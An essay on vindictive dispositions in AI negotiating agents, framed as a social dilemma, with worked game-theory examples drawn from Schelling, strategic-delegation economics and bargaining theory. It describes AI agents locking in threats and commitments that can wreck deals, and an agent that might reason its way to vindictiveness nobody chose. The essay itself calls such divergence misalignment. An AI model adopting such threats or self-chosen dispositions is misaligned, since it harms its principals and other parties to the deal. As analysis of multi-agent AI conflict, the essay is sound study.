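# Vindictive dispositions as a social dilemma among AI developers and agents

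## What a vindictive disposition is and why adopting one can be a dilemma

A vindictive disposition is an agent's standing tendency to harm whoever wrongs or refuses it, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off at the time. The agent may be a person, a state or software that negotiates on somebody's behalf. Since the 1950s economists, and later psychologists, have argued that such a tendency can benefit the agent, because other people give way to avoid provoking it. With AI, developers and users can choose whether an agent has this tendency. If each chooses it for the advantage it brings, they may all end up worse off than if none had.

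Suppose two manufacturers can save $100,000 by placing one bulk order together, and each sends an AI purchasing agent to negotiate how to divide the saving. If the agents don't agree, there is no joint order and no saving. Both are plain agents, meaning they retaliate only when retaliation pays at that moment, and they settle on $50,000 each. The first firm then replaces its agent with one that treats any share below $70,000 as a slight and retaliates by refusing the joint order, and it makes sure the second firm knows this. The second firm's agent can now insist on half and get nothing, or accept $30,000. It accepts the $30,000, so the joint order goes ahead and the first firm gets $20,000 more than it did before.

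The second firm notices and installs the same kind of agent. Now each agent demands $70,000 of the $100,000 saving and treats the other's demand as a slight, so the order falls through. If both agents took offence only at shares below $50,000, they would split the saving evenly as before. But the firms would then have gained nothing from the change, and they could now lose the whole order over a misread message.

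### Why a costly threat needs a guarantor

It wouldn't help the first firm to keep its plain agent and have it threaten to walk out, because the other side wouldn't believe the threat. Once the other side has offered $30,000 and refused to move, a plain agent compares $30,000 with nothing and takes the money. The other side can predict this, so it makes the low offer anyway.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out from ordinary threats. A firm that warns it will cut its price if a competitor does is making an ordinary threat, because it is only telling others what it would want to do anyway. Someone who makes the first kind of threat does not want to carry it out, either before the event or after, but has good reason to become unable to back down, since a threat that works never has to be carried out.

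The remedy is commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that others can see and respond to. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Nobody will believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also saw that this could easily fail. The seller might pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, or might already have committed himself to accepting no less than $19,000.

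A desire for revenge can take the place of the bet. Schelling briefly notes that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the damage to himself, though this option is probably "most readily available to the truly revengeful". Two economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, later put such feelings at the centre of a theory of emotion. Hirshleifer's essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) states the idea in its title. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) pairs anger with guilt, according to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012). Guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they would be better off letting the matter drop.

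Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, gives a fuller account of the argument, which he also credits to Schelling, the biologist Robert Trivers, and the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. On this view, righteous anger deters if it is uncontrollable and unaffected by how much revenge would harm the avenger. It also has to be visible. Pinker compares it to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically but deters nobody because its builders have kept it secret. Finally, the anger has to be hard to fake. Otherwise people could feign rage to win concessions without facing the dangers of taking revenge, and once enough of them did so, nobody would take any rage seriously.

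*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) tests the effect of displayed anger in an online game where one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Before the offer, the second player sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, which people tend to believe anyway, her expression made no difference. So anger added credibility where words alone lacked it. However, the second player was a trained actress working for the experimenters, and the fact that proposers offered more in response to acted anger counts against the claim that the signal is hard to fake. The stakes were also small, at one dollar. Theory on the question is still developing. *Credible Threats* (2025) models spoken threats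 as working through beliefs and emotions, and finds that they can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none.

### Spite, aggression and ordinary reciprocity

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists vengefulness, aggression and spitefulness among the conflict-prone traits that competitive training could favour in AI systems. These traits give the other side quite different reasons to behave well, so this section distinguishes them, although people often don't in ordinary speech.

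Spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake, even without provocation. In bargaining, mild spite can look just like vindictiveness. An agent that counts every dollar the other side gains as fifty cents lost will refuse any share below a third, and a rival that knows this will offer more. But if the rival has behaved well and the agent can damage it at little loss to itself, a spiteful agent will do so, while a vindictive agent won't because it has no quarrel with the rival.

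An aggressive agent starts conflicts by attacking or threatening in order to take something, and a plain agent will do that too whenever it benefits from doing so. A vindictive agent may never strike first. The distinction is less clear when an agent's notion of a slight expands to include any refusal. For example, the purchasing agent that takes offence at $69,000 calls its response retaliation, but the other firm could fairly call it extortion.

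Reciprocity is the hardest to tell apart from vindictiveness. When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, punishing a cheat can benefit the punisher, and a plain agent that looks ahead will do it. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has its reputation in later accidents to protect. Its lawsuit may lose money today and earn it back over the following years. Retaliation that benefits the agent in the long run falls outside the definition of a vindictive disposition.

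A last deal that nobody else will ever hear about would cleanly distinguish a reciprocator, which would take the $30,000, from a vindictive agent, which would still cancel the order. But few real dealings are like that, so someone who sees an agent punish a cheat often can't tell which kind of agent it is.

### Choosing the agent before the agents meet

The idea that a person can gain by acting against his own interest is puzzling. If he wants revenge enough to make sacrifices for it, then he prefers revenge, and it is unclear in what sense he has lost anything. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, also reject the game-theoretic model on which Frank's theory is based and ask how much of the theory, if any, can be kept without it.

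The puzzle about preference is easier to handle when the one who chooses the disposition is distinct from the one who has it. The chooser is called the principal, and is the developer, firm, state or user whose interests count as the payoff. In the first stage, each principal chooses its agent's disposition. In the second, the agents meet and act on those dispositions. The first stage is itself a game, the adoption game, with payoffs set by how the chosen agents then interact. A principal can calmly choose an agent that will later act in a way no calm person would, and can measure the result in dollars.

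*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) has a similar model, which explains a person's tastes by their power to bind that person to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes. Economists use the term strategic delegation when a principal gives a decision to an agent with different preferences because others will respond to the agent's preferences. Schelling describes a threatener who hands the matter over to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs. The vindictive purchasing agent is a software version of that employee.

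Three kinds of actor can choose an AI agent's disposition, and their incentives differ. The first is a developer, which may fix a model's disposition for every customer at once when it trains the model. Some of those customers will negotiate with each other, so the developer has some reason to care about what both sides lose when a deal is ruined. It also has reason to worry that customers will leave for a rival whose agents win more. The second is a user, such as the manufacturer that selects or instructs a purchasing agent, which bears only its own gains and losses. The third is an agent that can modify itself or build a successor, a possibility that Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects to change how such systems interact. In this case, the principal is the system before the change and the agent is the system after it, so the payoff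 is measured by the goals the system had before the change. Otherwise, a system that had made itself value revenge could count a ruined deal as a success, and the dilemma would disappear only because the payoffs had been redefined.

### Which game it is

In a social dilemma, individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than they would be under another available outcome. The adoption game might be one of several kinds.

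In a Prisoner's Dilemma, adopting a vindictive disposition is each side's best choice whatever the other does, yet both prefer that neither adopt. In Chicken, each side wants to adopt only if the other does not, and the worst outcome is that both adopt. In a stag hunt, each side wants to do what the other does, and both prefer that neither adopt. Clifton uses two quantities to describe such games. Greed is what a party gains by turning on a partner who cooperates, and fear is the loss it avoids by not cooperating with a partner who doesn't. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

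With the numbers given so far, the two manufacturers are playing Chicken. A firm that faces a vindictive agent gets $30,000 if it keeps its plain agent and nothing if it adopts a vindictive one too. But if two vindictive agents clash only one time in five and otherwise split the saving evenly, each firm averages $40,000, which is more than $30,000 but less than the $50,000 they both had at the start. This change in how often the agents clash is enough to turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. It would be a stag hunt if a lone vindictive agent gained nothing, perhaps because plain agents took their business elsewhere, while a plain agent stuck with a vindictive partner still did worse than one that could retaliate.

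Whether the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt affects what it would take for firms to abstain. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a mutual promise to abstain does little without enforcement, because each firm would rather adopt a vindictive disposition even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. In a stag hunt, good evidence of the other side's restraint is enough, though no single party can bring about the change. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives a version of the stag hunt in which two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. A player who turns friendly while the other stays aggressive drops from 20 to 0.

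Chicken has a different danger because it rewards haste. The first side to commit wins if the other finds out in time, and Clifton warns that AI agents or their human overseers may therefore rush to commit to threats. A side that learns of the other's commitment before making its own does best to remain non-vindictive and give in, so Chicken can also settle into a lasting division in which some players extract concessions from others.

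### Three claims to test

The worry about vindictive AI agents depends on three claims, and each could fail separately.

The first is that an agent gains by being the only one to adopt the disposition. This requires the other side to see the disposition, believe in it, and still be free to change its behaviour. The other side must also be unable to avoid the encounter without giving up too much. Schelling lists several defences for the target of a threat: act before the threat arrives, commit first, share the risk with others, be unreachable, or be too stubborn to listen. If the target is that stubborn and the threatener has committed anyway, both lose. In a world of stubborn or absent partners, a vindictive disposition has only disadvantages for the agent that adopts it.

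The second claim is that a vindictive disposition does harm when everyone adopts it. The concessions it wins then cancel out, because nobody can collect $70,000 from a partner who demands the same. It is less clear how much harm follows. Universal vindictiveness might deter slights so well that agents rarely carried out any revenge, and Pinker notes that in societies beyond the reach of the law, a reputation for vengeance may be a person's only protection against raids. But when deterrence fails, revenge can cost far more than the stakes justify. Pinker's example is the Falklands war of 1982, when Britain fought Argentina over islands of almost no economic or strategic importance. According to Frank, Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life for the same money.

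The third claim is that AI makes adoption easy enough to start a race. Pinker describes a small race between protesters and a railway company. The protesters lie down on the line, so the driver stops the train. The company then has the driver set the train to a crawl, get off and walk beside it, and the protesters have to scramble. Next time they handcuff themselves to the rails, and the company sends a nearsighted driver. People cannot easily change their own tempers to commit themselves in this way. AI developers face fewer obstacles because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, they can update a system's parameters efficiently and rewrite its components almost at will, while biological evolution depends on the slower process of natural selection.

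However, ease of change can also make a vindictive disposition less credible. A firm that can install one quickly can perhaps remove it just as quickly, and can easily announce one whether or not it exists. Unless other parties can inspect the software or have some other grounds for believing in the disposition, they have little reason to give way, so firms gain little by racing to adopt one.

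## Game theory: choosing an agent's disposition once

Suppose a vindictive disposition is visible, permanent and impossible to fake, and two principals each choose an agent, once and at the same time. Whether the principals end up worse off depends on how much a vindictive agent wins against a plain one, how much two vindictive agents can expect to lose against each other, and how two plain agents would have treated each other.

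### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Two agents have 10 to divide between their principals. Two plain agents take 5 each. A vindictive agent gets 7 against a plain one, which gets 3. Two vindictive agents clash with probability q, and a clash leaves each principal with −2, because the deal fails and the agents use up resources hurting each other. If they don't clash, they split the 10 evenly.

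The gain from adopting alone is g = 7 − 5 = 2. The total stays at 10, so a principal whose plain agent faces a vindictive one loses g. In a clash, each side loses L = 5 − (−2) = 7 compared with an even split. Two vindictive agents earn their principals an average of 5(1 − q) − 2q = 5 − 7q = 5 − qL each. The table gives the payoff to the principal choosing the row.

| | Rival's agent is plain | Rival's agent is vindictive |
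|---|---|---|
| **Plain agent** | 5 | 3 |
| **Vindictive agent** | 7 | 5 − 7q |

Against a plain agent, adopting the vindictive disposition is always better, because it yields 7 instead of 5. Against a vindictive agent, adopting it yields 5 − qL, while staying plain yields 5 − g, so adopting is better if qL is less than g. With these numbers, that means q is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

Below that threshold, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both principals adopt and get 5 − qL when they could have had 5. If q is 0.2, for example, each averages 3.6. Either could go back to a plain agent, but it would then get 3 while the other got 7.

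All of the waste comes from clashes. When only one side adopts, one principal gains 2 at the other's expense, and the total is still 10. If vindictive agents never clashed, universal adoption would return each principal to 5. Here q is a given number, and bargaining theory addresses why two committed agents might fail to agree.

When q is above 2/7, the game is Chicken, because a principal facing a vindictive agent would rather accept a payoff of 3 than risk a clash. The game then has two stable outcomes, and in each, one principal adopts a vindictive agent and the other gives way. These outcomes split the total payoff very unequally, but none of it is lost.

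There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side adopts with probability p. A principal that stays plain gets 5 against a plain rival and 5 − g against a vindictive one, so it averages 5 − pg. A principal that adopts gets 5 + g against a plain rival and 5 − qL against a vindictive one, so it averages 5 + g − p(g + qL). Each side is willing to randomize only if these averages are equal, which happens when p = g/(qL). Each side then averages 5 − g²/(qL).

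If q = 0.5, then qL is 3.5. Each side adopts with probability 2/3.5, or about 0.57, and earns about 3.86. A clash requires both sides to adopt and then fall out, so its probability is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.16.

The principals do better here than at q = 0.2, when they earned 3.6 and clashed in a fifth of all meetings. Vindictive agents are now more dangerous to each other, which deters enough principals from adopting to more than offset the extra danger. The average is lowest just below the threshold of q = 2/7, where everybody still adopts and each side earns barely more than 3. Above the threshold it rises again, reaching about 4.43 when two vindictive agents are certain to clash.

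This result is not very reassuring, because it assumes that both principals know q. If they believe q is 0.2 when it is 0.5, both will adopt and average only 1.5. They could easily make this mistake with a new kind of agent, because nobody has yet seen many such agents meet.

### When vindictive agents prevent harm

Now suppose that after the even split, each agent can encroach on the other, for example by using the other firm's confidential designs. Encroaching raises the payoff of the agent's own principal by 3 and lowers the other principal's by 5. Plain agents will encroach on each other, because neither has to fear that the other will retaliate when retaliating wouldn't benefit its principal. Each principal therefore ends up with 5 + 3 − 5 = 3.

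Two vindictive agents leave each other's designs alone, because each knows that the other would retaliate even at a loss. They still sometimes clash over misunderstandings, so their principals average 5 − 7q as before. At q = 0.2 this is 3.6, so both principals do better than they would with plain agents, when they average 3.

Encroachment is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each plain agent gains 3 by encroaching, whatever the other does, but when both encroach, each has a net loss of 2. Vindictive dispositions remove that dilemma but lead to an occasional clash. Pinker's societies beyond the reach of the law face this kind of situation.

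Whether there is a social dilemma also depends on what happens when a vindictive agent meets a plain one. Suppose the vindictive agent encroaches and the plain one doesn't dare to, so the vindictive agent's principal gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Each principal then does best by adopting a vindictive agent, which yields 8 instead of 3 against a plain agent and 3.6 instead of nothing against a vindictive one. There is no social dilemma in this case, because both principals prefer the result to universal restraint, and an agreement to use only plain agents would leave each of them 0.6 worse off.

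This doesn't hold for every q. At q = 0.4, a vindictive pair averages 2.2, less than the 3 a plain pair earns. But each principal still prefers 2.2 to the 0 it would get by staying plain against a vindictive rival, so the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The same disposition can therefore be harmful or helpful, depending on the game the agents play after their principals have chosen them. If contracts and courts already stop firms from using each other's designs, vindictive agents have little encroachment left to prevent, and the first set of numbers fits the situation better.

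### Aggressive managers in a duopoly

Economists studied a version of the adoption game in the 1980s, with firms' owners as principals and their managers as agents. John Vickers published an early model of this strategic delegation in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) then examined what happens when owners write their managers' incentive contracts before the managers compete. Both papers conclude that owners who want to maximise profit will not tell their managers to maximise it.

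A Cournot duopoly shows why. Two firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the price at which buyers would stop buying altogether (the demand intercept) is 30 more than the cost of making a unit, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. A firm's profit is then its own output × (30 − total output).

In the first case, both managers maximise profit. If the rival produces y, a manager's best output is (30 − y)/2. When both follow this rule, each produces 10, the price is 10 above cost, and each firm earns 100.

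Now one owner gives its manager a bonus of 6 for each unit sold, and makes sure the rival knows. The owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to match, so the bonus itself costs nothing. This manager treats every unit as worth 6 more than it is and produces (36 − y)/2. The other manager still follows the old rule. Solving the two equations gives outputs of 14 and 8 and a price 8 above cost. The aggressive firm earns 14 × 8 = 112, and its rival earns 8 × 8 = 64.

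If the second owner introduces the same bonus, both managers produce 12, the price is only 6 above cost, and each firm earns 72.

| Managers | Outputs | Price above cost | Profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| One is aggressive | 14 and 8 | 8 | 112 and 64 | 242 |
| Both are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 | 288 |

For the owners this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each earns more with an aggressive manager whatever the other does (112 rather than 100, or 72 rather than 64). The last column shows the buyers' gain, which is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. When both managers become aggressive, the owners together lose 56 and buyers gain 88. So when a social dilemma is said to leave "everyone" worse off, "everyone" means the principals who are playing. People outside the game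 may benefit or be harmed. If two manufacturers' agents wreck a joint order, for instance, the supplier loses business too.

The aggressive firm gains only because its rival cuts output from 10 to 8. If the rival's manager hadn't heard about the bonus and kept producing 10, the aggressive manager would produce 13, the price would be 7 above cost, and the firm would earn 91. A secret bonus would therefore cost the owner 9, whereas one the rival knows about brings in an extra 12.

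The game also depends on the size of the bonus. Owners who could set any amount would choose 6, because against a rival with a bonus of 6 no other amount earns more than 72. Suppose instead that the only aggressive contract available has a bonus of 12. A firm that adopts it alone earns 108, so the contract is still tempting. If both firms adopt it, each earns 28, which is less than the 36 an owner gets by keeping a profit-maximising manager against an aggressive one, so the game becomes Chicken. With a bonus of 18, even a lone adopter would earn only 88, and neither owner would want the contract.

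This matters when the choice is between two fixed options. In *Sales or Profits* (Brady, 2025), managers first choose whether to maximise profit or sales, then decide how much to produce. A manager who cares only about sales revenue ignores the cost of production, which has the same effect as a bonus equal to that cost. In the market above, the choice would therefore be a Prisoner's Dilemma at a unit cost of 6 and Chicken at a unit cost of 12. By the same logic, principals who can adjust how aggressive their agents are may all choose moderate aggression, but if the only aggressive option is extreme, perhaps only one side will choose it.

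Delegation can also make agents gentler. Sklivas finds that delegation moves the market towards collusion when managers choose prices, and towards perfect competition when they choose quantities. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners whose firms compete on price reward their managers at less than the true marginal profit, which makes the managers less eager to sell.

Suppose two firms sell different but competing products that cost nothing to make. Each firm sells 30 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both managers maximise profit, they charge 10 and each firm earns 200. If one owner tells its manager to treat each unit as costing 1.50, that firm charges 10.80 and earns about 201, while its rival charges 10.20 and earns about 208. If both owners do this, both firms charge 11 and earn 209 each. Buyers lose because they pay higher prices. When one firm raises its price,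 its rival's most profitable price rises too, so each owner gains from having a manager who prices less aggressively, and gains more when the rival has one too.

An aggressive manager produces too much whether or not the rival has provoked it, so it isn't strictly vindictive. The harm is also milder in the duopoly than in the bargaining example, since nothing breaks down and the owners lose a predictable part of their profit. Both cases give people a reason to choose an agent for its effect on the other side, and the choice works only if the other side knows about it. Fershtman and Judd add that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are unsure what production will cost, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

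### Why some distortion usually pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why these examples are not just special cases. They describe a disposition as a gap between the payoff a player tries to maximise and the payoff the player actually gets. Each player's type, τ, measures the size of this gap, and a player with τ = 0 maximises the actual payoff.

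A disposition affects a player's real payoff directly, because the player no longer makes the best choice against what the other player is doing, and indirectly, because the other player reacts to the disposition. For a small distortion, the direct effect is negligible because a smooth payoff function is nearly flat around its maximum, but the indirect effect need not be negligible.

If the bonus in the duopoly is 1 instead of 6, and the rival keeps producing 10, the firm's profit falls from 100 without a bonus to 99.75. If the rival sees the bonus and reacts, profit rises to about 103.1. The direct loss is a quarter of the square of the bonus, so it almost vanishes for small bonuses, while the gain from the rival's reaction is roughly proportional to the bonus.

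In a companion paper, the same three economists show that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it. The beneficial distortion may go in either direction. In a family of dispositions running from altruism to spite, for example, it could be mild altruism.

Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for the sign of the type that wins out. That sign is the product of three others, which represent whether a higher action by the other player helps or hurts, whether a higher action by one player makes the other want to raise or lower its own, and whether the disposition pushes a player's action up or down.

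In one application of the rule, two players each choose an action, such as a level of effort or investment. A player's real payoff is x(α − x − by), where x is its own action and y is the other's. Each player's action lowers the other's payoff when b is positive and raises it when b is negative. If players can differ in how much they care about the other's payoff, the winning type puts a weight of −b/(2 + b) on it. The weight is −1/9 when b = 0.25, which is mild spite, and 1/4 when b = −0.4, which is a fair amount of altruism.

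If players instead differ in how optimistic they are, the winning type overestimates α by b²α/(4 + 2b − b²). As b approaches 1, the game becomes the Cournot duopoly described above. With α = 30, the overestimate then approaches 6, which equals the bonus the owners chose, so an overoptimistic manager serves an owner as well as a manager on commission does.

They study dispositions that spread because they succeed, but their calculation uses a "types game", in which each player picks a type and receives the resulting real payoff. This is the same as the adoption game. Whether a disposition survives over generations is a separate question.

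All of this depends on other players observing the disposition. Heifetz and colleagues also analyze the case where players observe each other's types in only some of their encounters. With α = 30 and b close to 1, the winning overestimate is 6 when players always see each other's types, about 3.2 when they see them half the time, about 0.7 when they see them one time in ten, and zero when they never see them. At least in this example, weak observation reduces the incentive to distort without removing it.

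These results show that a player can benefit from some degree of distortion. They don't show that a player benefits from a distortion as large as a disposition to wreck a deal over a small slight. The results on which type wins also assume that each pair of types leads to only one equilibrium, whereas in bargaining many different settlements may be stable. A distortion that benefits each player separately can leave both worse off, as mutual spite does in the example with b = 0.25, or better off, as mutual altruism does in the example with b = −0.4.

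### Choosing the preferences of AI agents

An owner hiring a manager is limited by who is available and what a contract can specify. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that these limits are looser for AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. They note that principals in the delegation literature often want a negotiator less desperate to reach agreement than they are. People could give an AI agent such preferences quite freely.

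They suggest that economists could study this as a "preference selection game", a version of the adoption game in which the agents bargain over a surplus. They warn that the freedom to choose could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. Their chapter surveys open questions and doesn't solve the game, so they raise this only as a possibility. The race to the bottom would happen in the worked example with q = 0.2, but in the version with encroachment, the same freedom would make both sides better off.

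Hadfield and Koh also give reasons to doubt that principals would get the agents they chose. Designers can't specify rewards for every situation, just as parties to a contract can't foresee everything, so nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. The chapter cites 2025 research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. A firm that wants an agent to take offence at a share below $70,000 might get one that takes offence at a late reply. In the worked example, this raises q, perhaps without the principals realising it.

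Buyers of AI agents face a related problem because an agent's value depends on which agents other people have bought. Hadfield and Koh describe one type of agent that works best with others of its own type, and another that does well by exploiting the first. A vindictive agent is the exploiting type when it meets plain agents, and its value to its owner falls as more people buy one. At q = 0.2, it earns its owner 7 in a market of plain agents and 3.6 in a market of vindictive ones.

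In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) begins by observing that economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, while people who build AI systems have to choose them. They also have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Cars of the same make may share software and data, for example, so it is unclear whether each car has its own AI.

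Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars passing each other, each able to drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both would do better if both drove defensively. If the cars run the same algorithm, they will both do the same thing, so there's a case for driving defensively even on selfish grounds. He writes that whoever designs the algorithm has "a strong form of commitment power and might as well use it".

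A designer may find it hard to use that power for restraint, because buyers want an agent that favors their interests. Conitzer cites research arguing that people would be unlikely to buy a self-driving car that didn't put its occupants first. Selling "selfish" cars might then save more lives, if it led enough people to switch to a safer technology. Buyers of a negotiating agent presumably also want it to put their financial interests first.

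Conitzer also discusses an agent that would be vindictive on principle. According to functional decision theory, a proposal from philosophers and AI researchers, an agent should generally act as it would have committed in advance to act. Conitzer imagines somebody who can predict an agent's actions perfectly and will pay it $100 if it would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. This person has already decided not to pay. The theory recommends causing the disaster anyway, because an agent that reliably did so would have received the money. Conitzer finds this unacceptable. If he has the theory right, an agent could reason its way to a vindictive disposition that nobody chose for it.

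An agent with a vindictive disposition doesn't share its principal's preferences. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood measure this difference by comparing the agents' payoffs with the principals' over all possible outcomes, including those the agents will never reach. By this measure, an agent that prefers a ruinous clash to a share of 3 is partly misaligned with its principal even if its threats always work. Sourbut and colleagues treat such misalignment as a failure of control. They set aside how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, and those responses may give a principal a reason to want a misaligned agent.

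### When one provider supplies many agents

In the examples so far, each of the two principals has one agent. An AI company may supply agents to thousands of parties who deal with one another, and this changes its incentives. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses a "meta-game" in which the players are AI providers that each guide many users. If all of a provider's users are on the same side of the interaction, such as buyers who never deal with other buyers, the provider's interests are its users' interests multiplied by their number. The overall outcomes are then exactly the equilibria of the original game, so a few large providers do no better than many independent users would.

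The paper considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two providers that have users on both sides. It proves that once one provider has a large enough share of the users, it does worse than the smaller one in every equilibrium.

In the worked example, suppose q is 0.2, users meet at random, and each provider must give all its users the same kind of agent. One provider has 80% of the users and the other has 20%. If the large provider supplies vindictive agents, most of the clashes will be between its own customers, so it does better to supply plain agents even though the small provider supplies vindictive ones. The large provider's users then average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, and the small provider's users average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 6.32. If the large provider also switched to vindictive agents, everyone would get 3.6.

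So a dominant provider has a selfish reason for restraint, but it may not stay dominant. Its customers can see that the other company's users earn 6.32, and each would gain by switching. As they leave, the provider protects fewer of its users by holding back. When its share drops below 30%, it does better to supply vindictive agents as well, and every user's payoff falls to 3.6.

The examples have also allowed only two kinds of agent, but software could behave differently towards different opponents. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes an agent that does this. It behaves like the members of an inefficient population when it meets them, but cooperates with others of its own kind. In the worked example, such an agent would get 7 against a plain agent, 3.6 on average against an ordinary vindictive one and 5 against a copy of itself. It would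 never do worse than an ordinary vindictive agent and would sometimes do better. Two principals who both chose it would return to an even split.

The same paper points out that a more complicated strategy is harder to learn and carry out. If this lowers a principal's payoff by 0.5, for instance, two principals who both choose the discriminating agent get 4.5 each, and neither gains by switching. But two principals with ordinary vindictive agents don't gain by switching either, because the first to switch would lose the 0.5 and still get only 3.6 against the other's vindictive agent. The choice between these two agents is a stag hunt, and principals who already have ordinary vindictive agents could stay stuck with them.

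## Bargaining theory: why two committed agents collide

The worked example took q, the chance that two vindictive agents clash, as given. Bargaining theorists have found several reasons why neither principal may hold back, even when both foresee that incompatible demands would ruin the deal and each would prefer a small share to nothing. The outcome depends largely on when each side learns of the other's commitment and whether a side can still back down afterwards.

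### Schelling's letters

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller each know the worst price the other would accept. One makes an offer with these words, and the other hears it and can only accept or refuse. Since nothing is uncertain, whoever speaks first wins, and there is never an impasse.

He then has the same people bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer as soon as it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. While the buyer's letter offering $16,000 is in the post, the seller may sign one demanding $19,000. Both are then bound, so there is no sale, even though they could have found a price that suited them both.

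Schelling doesn't calculate how often this would happen, and says only that each party must allow for the possibility that the other has already signed. He adds that poor communication favors a party known to be unreachable, because no letter can deter it from committing, and the other party knows it must hold back to prevent a stalemate. If both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret, since neither can stake its reputation on refusing a concession the public will never hear about.

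### Two AIs that each demand 60%

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a software version of the crossed letters. Two AIs are contesting a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, but the other AI needs time to verify this.

Suppose verification takes a day, and the first AI locks in its demand at noon on Monday. If the second AI hasn't locked in a demand by noon on Tuesday, it sees the first AI's commitment and settles for 40%. If it locks in its own demand before then, it does so without having seen the first one, and the two demands add up to 120%.

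A collision is more likely the longer it takes to verify a commitment. Suppose each AI locks in its commitment at a random moment during a ten-day period unless it has already verified the other's. With instant verification, they never collide. With a one-day delay, they collide if the two moments fall within a day of each other, which has a 19% chance of happening. With a five-day delay, the chance of a collision is 75%.

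The delay makes a collision possible, but whether an AI that knows about the delay would take the risk depends on the payoffs. Suppose that an impasse is worth nothing to either AI, and that they split the resource evenly if neither commits. An AI that commits gets 60 if the other holds back and nothing if the other also commits. An AI that holds back gets 50 if the other does too and 40 if the other commits. Committing is therefore better whenever there is less than a 20% chance that the other has already committed unseen.

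If both must decide before either can verify anything, they are playing Chicken. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks in 20% of the time, so they collide 4% of the time and average 48 each. They collide even though both have judged the risk correctly and neither wishes the other harm. If the only possible commitment were a demand for 90%, each would lock in 80% of the time, because the larger prize justifies a larger risk. They would then collide 64% of the time and average 18 each.

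To avoid a collision, each AI could add an escape clause to its commitment, so that it demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might expect others to exploit the clause. A rival that knows about it can demand 60% unconditionally and be sure of getting it, so each AI has a reason to leave the clause out. The Center's own proposal, safe Pareto improvements, mostly aims to make failed bargaining less destructive.

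### Commitments that may not hold

Schelling's letters are final once signed, but in a formal model the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1982, bargainers don't know in advance whether they will be able to back down. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes that model and reproduces its main results in a simpler setting.

Both sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the game ends. Otherwise, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and both decide simultaneously whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. The loss is either zero or more than the prize is worth. In the second case, which has probability s, the side's commitment holds.

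If the two manufacturers have $100,000 to divide and s is 0.4, an even split isn't stable. When one firm demands $75,000 and the other asks for $50,000, there is a 16% chance that both commitments hold and the order is lost. Even with that risk, the first firm averages $52,500, which is more than the $50,000 it would get from an even split.

Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which each side demands a share of (1 + s)/2, which here is $70,000. Each firm sticks to its demand if its commitment holds and gives way if it doesn't, and if both give way they split the money evenly. The order is lost only when both commitments hold, which happens with probability s², or 16%. Each firm averages $42,000. A firm that cut its demand to $50,000 would average $33,600. One that raised it to $80,000 would make its rival stand firm in every case and average $18,000.

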